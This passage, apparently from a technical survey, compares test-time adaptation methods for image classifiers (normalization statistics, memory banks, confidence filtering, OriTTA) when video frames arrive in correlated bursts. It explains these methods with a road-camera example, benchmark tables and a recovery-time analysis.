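The layer's effect also seems to depend heavily on the network and dataset. In Tomar and colleagues' tests, it raised the error on CIFAR-100-C from 46.5% to 55.7%. *Feature-Based Instance Neighbor Discovery* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that it cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from about 26% to about 10%. One possible reason is that Gong and colleagues trained their networks with the layer in place, so an engineer who inserts it into a network that is already trained may not get the same benefit.

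### Slow averages from a balanced memory

RoTTA, Yuan and colleagues' method, goes back to statistics from many images but changes which images count and how quickly. It keeps a memory of 64 past images, balanced by predicted class, and moves its normalization statistics a small step towards those of the memory at each update:

$$\mu \leftarrow (1-a)\,\mu + a\,\mu_{\text{memory}}, \qquad \sigma^2 \leftarrow (1-a)\,\sigma^2 + a\,\sigma^2_{\text{memory}}.$$

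The statistics start at their training values, and $a = 0.05$. NOTE updates the stored statistics in its own layer in much the same way, with $a = 0.01$.

The rate determines which changes the system can follow. With one update per 64 frames, or about every two seconds of the drive, RoTTA's statistics move halfway to a new level in 30 seconds and 90% of the way in just over a minute and a half. These times assume that the memory already contains images of the new conditions, so the real delay is longer. At NOTE's rate, moving halfway takes about two and a half minutes.

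Either rate is fast enough for dusk. When brightness falls by 2 units a minute, RoTTA's average lags by only about 1.4 units. The one-minute tunnel is a bad case because the statistics match daylight when the car enters, are three quarters of the way to lamplight when it leaves, and then have to move back.

A slow average smooths over class bursts only if they are short. Twenty minutes of motorway driving contain more than 560 updates, enough for an unbalanced average to reflect only cars. Experiments by Gong and colleagues confirm that balance matters. On CIFAR-10-C, the error of an older method that keeps a running average of each batch's statistics rose from 21.7% in random order to 63.6% with class bursts. Ordinary batch normalization combined with NOTE's balanced memory had an error of 25.8% in random order and 27.5% with class bursts.

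When Yuan and colleagues removed RoTTA's normalization and kept the rest of the method, its error on streams with class bursts and changing corruptions rose from 25.2% to 75.4% on CIFAR-10-C, and from 35.0% to 51.3% on CIFAR-100-C. A balanced memory for the weight updates is therefore not enough if the network still normalizes incoming images with their own batch statistics.

The memory uses the model's predictions as class labels, so a shift that makes the model mistake most lorries for cars also unbalances the memory. Near-copies can fill a class's share of the memory with frames of a single vehicle, which may partly explain why RoTTA did so badly on the streams with duplicated images.

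### Keeping several sets of statistics

In Tomar and colleagues' method, UnMix-TNS, each layer stores $K$ sets of means and variances, called components, instead of images. The method treats the components as parts of one balanced distribution. They start as random variations on the training statistics, and together these variations match the original mean and variance on average.

When an image arrives, the layer compares its channel means $\tilde\mu$ with those of each component and turns the similarities into probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ that sum to one. It then moves each component's mean temporarily towards the image,

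$$\hat\mu_k = (1-p_k)\,\mu_k + p_k\,\tilde\mu,$$

and does the same for the variances. The statistics for normalizing the image are

$$\mu = \frac1K\sum_k \hat\mu_k, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac1K\sum_k\hat\sigma_k^2 + \frac1K\sum_k\hat\mu_k^2-\mu^2.$$

Finally, the layer moves each stored component a small step towards the images that resemble it most.

Suppose one component represents rainy lorries, with a mean of 2, and another represents rainy cars, with a mean of 4, and each has a variance of 0.25. Their combined mean is 3 and combined variance is 1.25, as in the balanced batch. These statistics stay roughly the same through a long run of cars because the lorry component barely changes.

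The method works less well when conditions change during such a run. If the rain begins on the motorway, the car component moves from 1 to 4, while the lorry component stays at its daylight value of −1. The combined mean becomes 1.5, so the first rainy lorry, at 2, falls on the positive side. The method can correct the lorry component only after some lorries have arrived.

Tomar and colleagues compared ways of setting the normalization statistics on streams with class bursts, without updating any weights. The first three columns give the errors when corruptions follow one another. The last column gives the average error over the same datasets when each batch contains several corruptions.

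| Statistics | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | Average, mixed corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (frozen model) | 43.5% | 46.5% | 82.0% | 57.3% |
| Current batch | 76.0% | 81.6% | 83.2% | 90.0% |
| Blend | 44.4% | 50.7% | 75.7% | 68.0% |
| Instance-aware layer | 29.1% | 55.7% | 85.0% | 56.6% |
| RoTTA's running average | 54.7% | 44.9% | 71.3% | 83.6% |
| UnMix-TNS | 26.8% | 39.2% | 70.4% | 58.8% |

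UnMix-TNS is the only option that beats the frozen model on all three datasets when corruptions follow one another. The test leaves out RoTTA's balanced memory and weight updates. With them, RoTTA had an error of 27.9% on CIFAR-10-C, close to that of UnMix-TNS.

The advantage is much smaller on real video. UnMix-TNS reduced the frozen model's error from 70.4% to 68.6% on the corrupted ImageNet-VID and from 81.7% to 81.1% on LaSOT. On the snowy versions of both datasets, it was slightly worse than the frozen model. UnMix-TNS also does not make weight updates safe. On ImageNet-C with successive corruptions, Tent's error was 88.2% with UnMix-TNS and 82.0% with ordinary batch statistics.

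When each batch mixes corruptions, UnMix-TNS loses its lead because it normalizes every image with statistics averaged over all the components. If some components describe fog and others noise, the average fits neither. Jiang and colleagues designed FIND for mixed batches. At each normalization layer, FIND links every image in the batch to the one with the most similar channel means and groups images connected by a chain of links. It then normalizes each group with a blend of 80% training statistics and 20% group statistics.

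Jiang and colleagues tested FIND on batches that contained all 15 corruptions. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 reached 29.2% accuracy with FIND, 25.6% with training statistics and 18.7% with batch statistics. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy was 71.5% with FIND, 57.4% with training statistics and 62.0% with batch statistics. A server receiving images from many cars in different weather would have batches like these, but a single car would have them mainly when entering or leaving a tunnel.

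UnMix-TNS and FIND both look for clusters of similar images. UnMix-TNS averages over the clusters, which is right if they are classes in the same weather, while FIND normalizes each cluster separately, which is right if they are kinds of weather. If FIND's clusters are classes instead, their statistics contain class signal, as those of a one-class batch do. The large weight on the training statistics reduces this problem but also leaves most of the shift in place. Neither method has labels that identify its clusters, which on a motorway in changing rain could be classes or kinds of weather.

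### Networks that do not use batch statistics

Some networks avoid the choice altogether. Group normalization divides the channels of each image into groups and computes one mean and one variance per group. For image $b$ and a group $G$ of $|G|$ channels,

$$\mu_{b,G}=\frac{1}{|G|HW}\sum_{c\in G}\sum_{h,w}F_{b,c,h,w}.$$

Layer normalization computes its statistics from all the features of one image. In a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and computes how they relate to each other, it uses all the features of one patch instead. In both cases it makes the same calculation in training and in use, and it uses no other images.

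If rain adds 3 to every channel in a group, group normalization removes the shift completely and preserves the differences between channels. If rain adds 3 to only one channel in a group of eight, the group's mean rises by just 0.375, and most of the shift remains. Group normalization therefore protects only partly against shift, although correlation between images doesn't affect its statistics at all. The order of images doesn't affect a frozen network with stored batch-normalization statistics either, so group normalization has this advantage only among models that adapt. Swapping it into a trained network also requires retraining.

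*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps an adapting model. The paper extends their 2023 work on SAR, a more cautious form of entropy minimization. They ran Tent on ImageNet-C at the highest severity with three networks. The table gives average accuracy, and a dash means they did not list an average.

| Test | ResNet-50, batch normalization | ResNet-50, group normalization | ViT-Base, layer normalization |
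|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0% | 30.6% | 29.9% |
| Tent, images sorted by class | 2.1% | 22.0% | 47.3% |
| Tent, one image at a time | 0.1% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| Tent, all corruptions mixed | – | 13.4% | 16.5% |
| Tent, sorted by class, one corruption after another without resets | – | 0.4% | 2.3% |

When images were sorted by class, Tent did worse than the frozen model on all 15 corruptions if the network used batch normalization, on 11 if it used group normalization and on 3 if it used layer normalization. However, when Niu and colleagues let Tent continue from one corruption to the next, the networks with group and layer normalization both ended up with almost no correct predictions, so avoiding batch statistics did not stop the weight updates from causing collapse.

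Normalization may not explain all of the differences. The transformer differs in architecture as well as in its normalization layer, and the two ResNets are ready-made models that may have been trained differently. Their frozen accuracies already differ by more than 12 points.

Group normalization can be a disadvantage when the images arrive in random order. On severe Gaussian noise with a uniform class mix, Tent improved the network with batch normalization but did worse than no adaptation on the one with group normalization. This is probably because statistics from class-balanced batches remove much of the shift before the weights change. In *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025) found that batch statistics alone raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 41.6% to 53.1% at medium severity.

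Their own method, AQR, applies a similar correction to networks with any kind of normalization. It records 101 percentiles of each channel on 10,000 training images, then adjusts the values in each test batch so that their percentiles match the recorded ones. This raised the accuracy of the group-normalized ResNet-50 from 55.7% to 58.1% and that of a fine-tuned ViT-Base from 60.0% to 63.8%. But AQR computes the test percentiles from the current batch, so temporal correlation would again distort the correction. In a batch of images of cars in the rain, for example, it would map the lower half of the values onto the training values of lorries.

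The choice of statistics also matters for some vision transformers. EfficientViT, for example, uses batch normalization for speed. Jiang and colleagues found that batch statistics lowered its average accuracy on mixed corruptions from 47.8% to 45.4%, while FIND raised it to 52.2%.

Transformers with layer normalization don't have this problem, but updating their weights can still lower accuracy. Mehrbod and colleagues found that Tent lowered the fine-tuned ViT-Base's accuracy from 60.0% to 54.9%, even at medium severity and with batches of 128. Tent made no difference to another ViT-Base trained only on ImageNet, so the outcome depends on more than the architecture. ViT-Base is also small by current standards, and these experiments do not show how often much larger models fail.

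Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, give the clearest sign that removing batch effects is not enough. They fed a ResNet-50 one image at a time, either in random order or one class after another. Tent's average accuracy on ImageNet-C was 24.1% in random order and 24.9% by class, so order made almost no difference. But on fog, its accuracy was 1.5% in both orders. Several newer methods also collapsed on fog, in up to two thirds of 100 runs.

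## Choosing which images may update the weights

The images that enter a weight update can themselves cause collapse. A long run of one class is the simplest case.

### How a run of one class leads to collapse

Suppose a model distinguishes only cars from lorries. Let $s$ be the score it gives "car" minus the score it gives "lorry", so that its probability for "car" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. In the rain, every car has $s = 1$ and every lorry has $s = -1$. The model is right about both, with 73% confidence. If entropy minimization could adjust each image's $s$ separately, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ would change it by

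$$\eta\, s\, p(1-p),$$

which is positive for cars and negative for lorries.

Tent updates scales and offsets that all images share, so it can't adjust images separately. For simplicity, suppose these updates change only a single number $b$, which is added to every image's $s$. Each step then changes $b$ by $\eta$ times the batch average of $s\,p(1-p)$. In an evenly mixed batch, each car contributes +0.197 and each lorry −0.197, so $b$ stays at zero. On the motorway every image is a car, so $b$ rises at every step. With a learning rate of 0.01, $b$ reaches 1 after about 460 batches, or 16 minutes.

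At that point a lorry would have $s = 0$, and the model would give each class a probability of 50%. By the end of the twenty minutes, $b$ is about 1.2. The first lorry in town has $s = 0.2$, so the model gives it a 55% probability of being a car, and entropy minimization raises that probability. Lorries now increase $b$, as cars do, and no images reduce it. Once all the model's predictions are nearly certain, $p(1-p)$ is close to zero, so later images hardly change the model and the collapse persists.

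Drift can grow even without bursts. If $b$ drifts to 0.1 in evenly mixed traffic, each car pushes it up by 0.206 and each lorry pushes it down by only 0.185, so the drift grows. If the images had started at $s = \pm 2$, or 88% confidence, the lorries would have pushed harder and corrected the drift. This may be why severe shift is dangerous even when images arrive in random order. Niu and colleagues ran Tent on shuffled images with Gaussian noise, using a ResNet-50 with group normalization, and found that it could end up predicting a single class, especially when the noise was severe. The gradients first became very large and then shrank rapidly.

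### When the update points the wrong way

The alignment experiment by Zhou and colleagues also covered milder class bursts, which show how the harm grows with correlation. Let $g_{\text{ent}}$ be the gradient of the entropy and $g_{\text{true}}$ the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which requires the correct labels. Their alignment score is

$$\tilde\alpha = \frac{\langle g_{\text{ent}},\, g_{\text{true}}\rangle}{\lVert g_{\text{true}}\rVert^2}.$$

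A small step on the entropy changes the true loss by about $-\eta\,\tilde\alpha\,\lVert g_{\text{true}}\rVert^2$. An alignment of 1 therefore means the step reduces the true loss as fast as a step with labels would, and a negative alignment means the true loss rises. The table gives averages over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C.

| Order of images | Alignment | Change in accuracy with Tent | Corruptions on which Tent helped |
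|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.171 | +14.66 points | 15 |
| Dirichlet parameter 0.1 | +0.157 | +13.65 points | 15 |
| Dirichlet parameter 0.01 | +0.090 | +3.61 points | 12 |
| Dirichlet parameter 0.001 | −0.028 | −12.65 points | 0 |

Once the average alignment is negative, a lower learning rate only slows the damage, and larger batches from the same motorway do not correct the direction of the updates.

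The sign of the alignment is more informative than its size. In random order, CIFAR-10-C had an alignment of only +0.066 but the largest gain, 22.96 points, while CIFAR-100-C had an alignment of +0.705 and a gain of 14.13 points. Normalization may explain part of the mismatch. In Gong and colleagues' earlier experiment, batch statistics alone provided almost 21 of the 23.5 points that Tent gained on CIFAR-10-C. In a network with batch normalization, class bursts would also distort the features used to compute both gradients, so the alignment experiment does not isolate the effect of choosing images.

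### Thinning the stream

The simplest way to choose the images for an update is to keep every $k$-th frame, wait until 64 have accumulated and take one gradient step. This removes most near-copies and needs fewer updates, but it has the same limits as a larger batch. Sixty-four frames taken ten seconds apart cover almost 11 minutes, which is long enough for the light to change at dusk but too short to include scenes beyond the motorway.

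None of the experiments below tests thinning alone, but an engineer can combine it with any of the memory banks, which keep images from before the burst.

### NOTE's balanced reservoir

NOTE, Gong and colleagues' method, starts from reservoir sampling, an old technique for drawing a fair sample from a stream of unknown length. The memory bank keeps the first $N$ images. After that, the $t$-th image enters with probability $N/t$ and replaces a randomly chosen stored image, so every image so far has the same chance of being in the bank.

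NOTE adds a rule about predicted classes. When the bank is full and a new image arrives:

1. The model predicts its class, and NOTE finds the class or classes with the most stored images.
2. If the new image belongs to a smaller class, it replaces a random image from a largest one.
3. If it belongs to a largest class, it enters with probability $m/n$, where $m$ is the number of stored images of that class and $n$ the number seen so far. It then replaces a random image of its own class.

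After every 64 images, NOTE updates its normalization statistics from the bank and takes one entropy-minimizing step on the scales and offsets.

The ablation compares this bank with a plain reservoir. All three versions use NOTE's normalization layer, and the figures are errors averaged over three runs.

| Version | CIFAR-10-C, bursts | CIFAR-100-C, bursts | CIFAR-10-C, random | CIFAR-100-C, random |
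|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer only | 24.6% | 54.5% | 24.6% | 54.5% |
| Plain reservoir | 20.5% | 48.2% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Balanced reservoir | 21.1% | 47.0% | 20.1% | 46.4% |

Adapting from a bank clearly helps, but balancing the bank by class adds little. With class bursts, balancing improves results by 1.2 points on CIFAR-100-C and worsens them by 0.6 on CIFAR-10-C, where the difference is within the variation between runs. These datasets have equal class frequencies overall, so a sample spread evenly over time is fairly balanced anyway. Balancing should matter more on a stream dominated by one class overall, which this test does not include.

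Sampling evenly over time also makes the bank slow to follow a shift. If the camera has seen cars for an hour in daylight and then for ten minutes at night, only about one in seven of the stored cars were seen at night. This lag may have contributed to NOTE's collapse on CIFAR-100-C when one corruption followed another.

### RoTTA's memory and slow teacher

RoTTA favours recent images. Yuan and colleagues divide its 64 places equally among the classes and give each stored image a score,

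$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-A/64}} + \frac{U}{\log C},$$

where $A$ is its age in frames, $U$ is the entropy of its prediction and $C$ is the number of classes. A high score marks an image as old or uncertain. If the new image's predicted class already has its full share, the image competes with others of that class. If the class is below its share and the bank is full, it competes with images from the largest classes. In both cases it replaces the highest-scoring competitor, but only if its own score is lower.

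The age term rises from 0.5 to a maximum of 1, so age alone cannot remove a confident image. Suppose the bank contains daylight images of cars with almost zero entropy, and fog raises the entropy of every new car image to 60% of its maximum. The new images score 1.1 and the old ones at most slightly more than 1, so the fog images don't enter the bank. The score protects the updates from unreliable predictions, but it can also exclude images of the conditions the model needs to adapt to.

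For the weight updates, RoTTA uses two copies of the network. The teacher makes the predictions. The student receives a heavily altered version of each stored image, with changed colours or geometry for example, and learns to match the teacher's prediction on a mildly altered version. Only the scales and offsets change. After each update, the teacher moves 0.1% of the way towards the student:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + 0.001\,\theta_{\text{student}}.$$

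With one update every 64 frames, the teacher takes nearly 25 minutes to move halfway to a fixed student. This makes the teacher's predictions less sensitive to a burst, but also slower to reflect a real change.

RoTTA also multiplies each stored image's loss by

$$\frac{e^{-A/64}}{1+e^{-A/64}}.$$

This is 0.5 for a new image and 0.009 after 300 frames, which is ten seconds of video. Soon after the car joins the motorway, each stored pedestrian image therefore has less than 2% of the influence of a new car image. RoTTA's normalization statistics still reflect the balanced bank because they count all images equally, but the weight update comes almost entirely from cars. An engineer who uses RoTTA on video should thin the frames first or replace 64 in the formula with a longer time, but this also gives old conditions more influence.

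Yuan and colleagues also removed parts of the method and tested the rest on their practical protocol, which combines shift and class bursts.

| Version | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.5% | 46.4% |
| Full RoTTA | 25.2% | 35.0% |
| Updates from the current stream, no bank | 47.1% | 46.3% |
| Bank, but ordinary entropy minimization | 78.2% | 95.0% |

The last row shows most clearly that balance alone is not enough. RoTTA kept its bank and its slow normalization statistics, but entropy minimization still made it far worse than the frozen model. The third row is harder to interpret because the bank also supplies images for normalization, so the bank's benefit may not come from better weight updates.

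On DomainNet, which moves between image types such as paintings and sketches, the gains were mostly small. A model trained on clip art had an error of 69.0% when frozen and 67.7% with RoTTA. The error of a model trained on rough drawings fell more, from 94.8% to 85.3%.

### Filtering by confidence

SAR, by Niu and colleagues, needs no memory bank. It first discards images whose predictions have high entropy, because some of these produce large, unreliable gradients. For the rest, it uses sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. With $g$ for the gradient of the average entropy $L$ at the current weights $\theta$, each update has two stages:

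$$\theta' = \theta + \rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta').$$

The first stage moves the weights a small distance $\rho$ in the direction that increases entropy fastest. The second stage computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. A bad update does less damage at a flat minimum.

Neither step changes the class mix. On the motorway, the images that pass the filter are still cars. In the two-class example, the model becomes less certain about lorries as $b$ rises from 0 to 1, so a confidence filter would start to discard lorry images while they were still lowering $b$. The filter helps after $b$ passes 1, when uncertain lorry images would raise $b$ further.

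Niu and colleagues' extension, SAR², keeps a running average of the network's internal features for each predicted class and adds two penalties. The first discourages different features from carrying the same information, because this redundancy rose sharply as soon as a model collapsed. The second applies when the model confidently assigns the mean of the class averages to one class. On a ResNet-50 with group normalization, SAR² was 21.9 percentage points more accurate than SAR when adaptation continued through successive corruptions with imbalanced classes.

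### Storing images that differ from recent ones

Another option is to select images for how much they differ from recent ones. Döbler, Marencke and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-Aware Buffer for Coping with Temporally Correlated Data Streams*, keep a running average $\bar y$ of the model's predicted probabilities. For a new prediction $\hat y$, they compute

$$w = 1 - \frac{\hat y\cdot\bar y}{\lVert\hat y\rVert\,\lVert\bar y\rVert}.$$

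If recent predictions average (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) for car, pedestrian and cyclist, a new image predicted as (0.95, 0.03, 0.02), a car, has a $w$ of about 0.001, while one predicted as (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), a pedestrian, has a $w$ of about 0.89. Only images with a $w$ above their batch's average may enter the bank. When the bank is full, a new image replaces the oldest image in the class that has the most images there.

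The method updates the weights only after it has replaced enough images from different classes (16 for a batch of 64), so a run of one class should pause the updates. The loss emphasizes confident and unusual predictions. After each update, the method replaces the weights with a mixture of 99% current weights and 1% source weights.

Since $w$ compares predictions, a second view of one car and the first view of another both look redundant if the model gives them the same probabilities.

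Döbler and colleagues tested several methods on two sequences of changing conditions, with images sorted by class. ImageNet-D109 contains natural image types, including photographs, paintings and sketches. They used a vision transformer with layer normalization, so the comparisons do not depend on batch statistics.

| Method | Images stored | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-D109 error |
|---|---|---|---|
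| Frozen model | 0 | 60.2% | 53.6% |
| SAR | 0 | 53.9% | 58.7% |
| RoTTA | 64 | 65.1% | 53.8% |
| NOTE | 64 | 89.4% | 54.1% |
| NOTE | 4,096 | 62.9% | 50.7% |
| Diversity-aware buffer | 64 | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Diversity-aware buffer | 256 | 62.1% | 50.5% |
| Diversity-aware buffer | 1,024 | 55.2% | 49.0% |
| Diversity-aware buffer | 4,096 | 49.6% | 49.1% |

The diversity-aware buffer began to beat the frozen model when it could hold about one image per class (ImageNet-C has 1,000 classes and ImageNet-D109 has 109). A road-camera model with four classes would need far fewer images. Storing 4,096 colour images at 224 by 224 pixels takes about 600 megabytes without compression. The comparison does not separate the buffer's effect from the effects of the loss weights and the 1% of source weights, so diverse storage may not explain all of the improvement.

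### Where a memory bank fails

As with RoTTA's normalization statistics, the balance in all these banks depends on the accuracy of the predicted classes. Suppose rain makes the model label 80% of lorries as cars but no cars as lorries. If equal numbers of cars and lorries pass, 44% of the images labelled "car" are really lorries. A bank with 32 places for each predicted class would then contain about 18 cars and 46 lorries. Training on the predicted labels would also train the model to classify 14 of those lorries as cars.

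The problem gets worse when the model collapses. If it labels every image a car, no new images enter the slots for other classes, but the bank still looks balanced by its stored labels. Yuan and colleagues give this circularity as one reason for limiting how aggressively RoTTA updates the model.

Old images can cause problems even when their predictions are correct. If the car joins the motorway in dry weather and rain begins ten minutes later, new images of cars in the rain enter the bank, but the pedestrians are still from the dry town. The bank can stay balanced only by keeping them, because no replacement rule can supply an image of a pedestrian in the rain before one has appeared. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that old or unreliable images can remain in RoTTA's memory because balance has priority.

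A class-balanced memory bank can still help when some of its images are old. Halfway through each corruption in the class-sorted ImageNet-C test, half the classes have not yet appeared under that corruption, so a well-balanced bank must represent them with images from the previous corruption. The diversity-aware buffer still did well with 4,096 images.

The ITD dataset, built from real object tracklets, is a harder test of memory. Alhuwaider and colleagues measured RoTTA's error at 53.4% on single frames in random order, 51.3% on whole tracklets in random order and 79.3% on tracklets in class bursts. Repetition of real frames did not increase RoTTA's error, unlike the exact duplicates in the earlier experiment, but the single-frame stream was much shorter and gave RoTTA fewer chances to adapt. Class bursts did increase the error, to well above the frozen model's 62.4% on single frames.

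Alhuwaider and colleagues suggested that RoTTA performed worse because its bank starts empty and some classes arrive late in the stream. Their remedy, ADVMEM, fills the bank with synthetic examples before the stream begins. It starts each example as random noise, assigns it a random class and adjusts the pixels until the model predicts that class.

Filling the empty bank with synthetic examples reduced RoTTA's error with class bursts from 79.3% to 75.5%. The bursts had increased the error by 28 points, so the empty bank was probably only a minor cause of that rise. With tracklets in random order, the synthetic examples made the error slightly higher, at 51.9%. Filling the bank with clean training images did not help.

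The effect also depended on how the model learned from the bank. On tracklets in random order, RoTTA's memory hardly helped Tent, whose error was still 93.8%. Synthetic examples lowered Tent's error to 78.9%. They lowered the error of SHOT-IM, which rewards confident individual predictions and a varied mix of classes overall, from 93.4% to 48.9%. With class bursts, SHOT-IM's error fell only from 93.6% to 91.7%.

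### Adapting from one image at a time

In October 2026, Hwang and colleagues introduced OriTTA, which updates the model after every image and sets a fixed target for each class before the stream begins. A classifier's final layer turns an image's features $z$ into one score per class, $w_c\cdot z+b_c$. Adaptation does not change this layer, so the layer can serve as a reference.

OriTTA first creates one synthetic image per class, much as ADVMEM does. It then chooses a central point $\omega$ where the class scores are nearly equal, close to the average features of the synthetic images. For class $c$, it subtracts the average of all the weight vectors from $w_c$ and scales the result to length one. This gives the direction $v_c$ in which the score for class $c$ rises fastest relative to the average score. The target is

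$$\mu_c = \omega + r\,v_c,$$

where $r$ is the median distance of the synthetic images' features from $\omega$, ignoring feature directions that don't affect the predictions.

OriTTA updates on a real image only if the image's features lie in a cone around the direction of its predicted class and are among the nearest fifth so far to that class's target. The update moves the features towards the direction $v_c$ and pulls them inward if they are too far from $\omega$. It changes only the scales and offsets of the normalization layers.

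OriTTA keeps one image per class in a memory bank to protect classes that are absent from the stream. The bank starts with the synthetic images, and OriTTA replaces them with real images whose predictions are sufficiently confident. Every 30 images, it pulls the features of up to 20 stored images back towards their targets. It uses the stored images' original labels because a deteriorating model could assign them wrong labels.

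This does not remove the circularity, since a lorry that the model confidently misclassifies as a car can still end up in the wrong place. But the target for cars stays fixed, whereas a target based on recent predictions could drift.

Hwang and colleagues also use the bank to detect collapse. They periodically classify its images with the current model, and if it assigns more than 25% of them to one class, they restore the source weights. The order of recent images affects this check less than it would affect a count of predictions on the incoming stream.

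The experiments covered all four combinations of fixed or changing conditions and random or class-sorted image order. The table gives average accuracy on ImageNet-C for a ResNet-50 with group normalization, updated on one image at a time. EATA minimizes entropy on images it selects as reliable and non-redundant.

| Method | One corruption, random order | One corruption, sorted by class | Successive corruptions, random order | Successive corruptions, sorted by class |
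|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1% | 24.9% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| EATA | 38.2% | 30.8% | 27.3% | 7.6% |
| SAR | 35.9% | 35.9% | 12.7% | 21.6% |
| OriTTA | 49.6% | 49.0% | 40.8% | 42.0% |

EATA's results show why the combined test is necessary. Sorting by class lowered its accuracy by 7.4 points, and successive corruptions lowered it by 10.9. If these losses were additive, its accuracy on the combined stream would be about 20%, but it was 7.6%. OriTTA lost accuracy mainly when corruptions followed one another, and sorting by class made little difference. The successive streams run fifteen times longer without an automatic return to the source weights, so some of the loss may come from their length rather than from changing conditions.

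OriTTA was the only method in the last column to exceed the 30.6% that Niu and colleagues reported for a frozen ResNet-50 with group normalization. In 100 shuffled runs on fog, where Tent and several newer methods had collapsed, OriTTA averaged 59.0% and never fell below 5%. Its advantage was much smaller on a vision transformer. With successive corruptions sorted by class, it reached 62.0% and the next best method reached 61.6%, a difference within the variation between runs.

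The evidence on shift and class order together therefore comes from RoTTA's streams, the class-sorted tests by Döbler and colleagues, SAR²'s continuous test and OriTTA's last column. NOTE's own tests and ITD vary the order under one condition at a time. None of the combined tests includes repeated frames.

OriTTA's settings would also need adjusting for the four-class road camera. With one stored image per class, a single mistake can assign two of the four images to the same class. Those two images make up 50% of the bank, enough to trigger a reset under the 25% rule. Hwang and colleagues also found that the cone becomes too narrow when there are few classes. On CIFAR-10, it excluded all ten synthetic images.

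Much of OriTTA's lead over SAR came from its collapse check rather than its choice of images. When Hwang and colleagues gave SAR the same check and reset, its accuracy on images sorted by class under successive corruptions rose from 21.6% to 38.5%, 3.5 points below OriTTA's.

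## Responding when conditions change

An adapting system has to choose how many past frames to use. Older frames may come from conditions that have ended, but using only the latest frames may cover little more than a single scene.

### How much of the past to use

Suppose a system estimates the current level of a feature by averaging the last $n$ frames. If the level drifts by $v$ per frame, the average reflects conditions about $n/2$ frames ago, so it is off by about $vn/2$. Noise of variance $s^2$ adds an error of variance $Cs^2/n$, where $C$ is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of an average. The expected squared error is therefore about

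$$\frac{v^2n^2}{4}+\frac{C s^2}{n}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad n=\left(\frac{2Cs^2}{v^2}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With $s = 1$ and $v = 0.01$, the best window is about 27 frames if the frames are independent and 72 if $C = 19$, the factor for an autocorrelation of $0.9^k$. The exact factor is a little below 19 in windows this short, which reduces the best length to about 65. The best window gets longer as correlation strengthens and shorter as drift speeds up. Even when both windows are at their best lengths, the squared error with $C = 19$ is about seven times as large as with independent frames.

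At dusk on the example drive, brightness falls by 2 units a minute. If it also varies from scene to scene with a standard deviation of 10 units, the best window is 18 seconds for independent frames and 48 seconds for $C = 19$. In the tunnel, brightness drops by 60 units at once. After 24 seconds, half of the 48-second window is still daylight frames, so the average is 30 units too high. These numbers are only illustrative because they are based on steady drift and a known $C$.

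An update rate also sets a window. A running average that moves a fraction $a$ of the way towards each new value has roughly the lag and noise of a plain average over the last $2/a$ values. RoTTA's rate of 0.05 gives a window of about 40 values, or 85 seconds. A gradient method's learning rate involves the same trade-off, because larger steps follow a shift faster but leave the weights noisier.

### Recovery time after one shift

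Zhou and colleagues express this trade-off as the time a model needs to recover after a shift. They measure excess error, which is the model's true loss minus that of a reference model. The reference is the model near the source weights with the lowest substitute loss, such as entropy. For a target excess error $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, the recovery time $\tau$ is the earliest step after which the probability of exceeding $\epsilon$ is at most $\delta$ at each step. A model can recover in this sense and still do badly in fog if the reference model also does badly in fog.

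Their baseline method takes one gradient step per batch with a fixed learning rate $\eta$. Under their assumptions, the expected excess error after $t$ steps is at most

$$E_1(1-2\eta\alpha\mu)^{t-1}+\frac{\zeta}{2\alpha\mu}+\frac{L\eta}{2\alpha\mu}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2C}{B}.$$

Here $E_1$ is the excess error just after the shift, $B$ is the batch size, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one image's gradient, and $\mu$ and $L$ are constants that describe the curvature of the loss. The alignment $\alpha$ measures how well the substitute gradient agrees with the true one, and $\zeta$ is the bounded error in that agreement.

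A higher learning rate shrinks the first term faster but enlarges the last, which is noise. To keep the noise below a fixed share of $\epsilon$, the learning rate has to be proportional to $\epsilon\alpha B/C$. The first term then takes on the order of $1/(\eta\alpha)$ steps to fade, so for fixed $\delta$ the recovery time is at most of order

$$\frac{C}{B\alpha^2\epsilon}\,\log\frac{\Delta_W+\epsilon}{\epsilon},$$

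where $\Delta_W$ limits the size of the shift. A shift ten times as large adds only a little to the recovery time, whereas halving the alignment quadruples it. The middle term doesn't depend on $\eta$ or $t$, so waiting longer cannot remove it. The guarantee requires $\zeta/(\alpha\mu)$ to be at most $\epsilon\delta/2$.

When $\zeta = 0$, the lower bound has the same order without the logarithm. It applies to any method that learns only from noisy substitute gradients. The proof uses two possible shifts whose best weights lie about $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ apart. No method can be close enough to the best weights in both cases until it can tell from the gradients which shift occurred. The two gradients differ by about $\alpha\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and the noise variance per batch is $\sigma^2C/B$, so telling them apart takes on the order of $C/(B\alpha^2\epsilon)$ batches. A better optimizer that uses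 the same gradients can therefore gain little in the worst case.

Zhou and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation with a single weight, whose best value jumps from 0 to 3. With batches of 16, doubling the alignment from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the recovery time from 77 steps to 19. Raising the batch size to 64 at the higher alignment cut the time to 6 steps. Measured recovery took roughly five times as long as the lower bound throughout.

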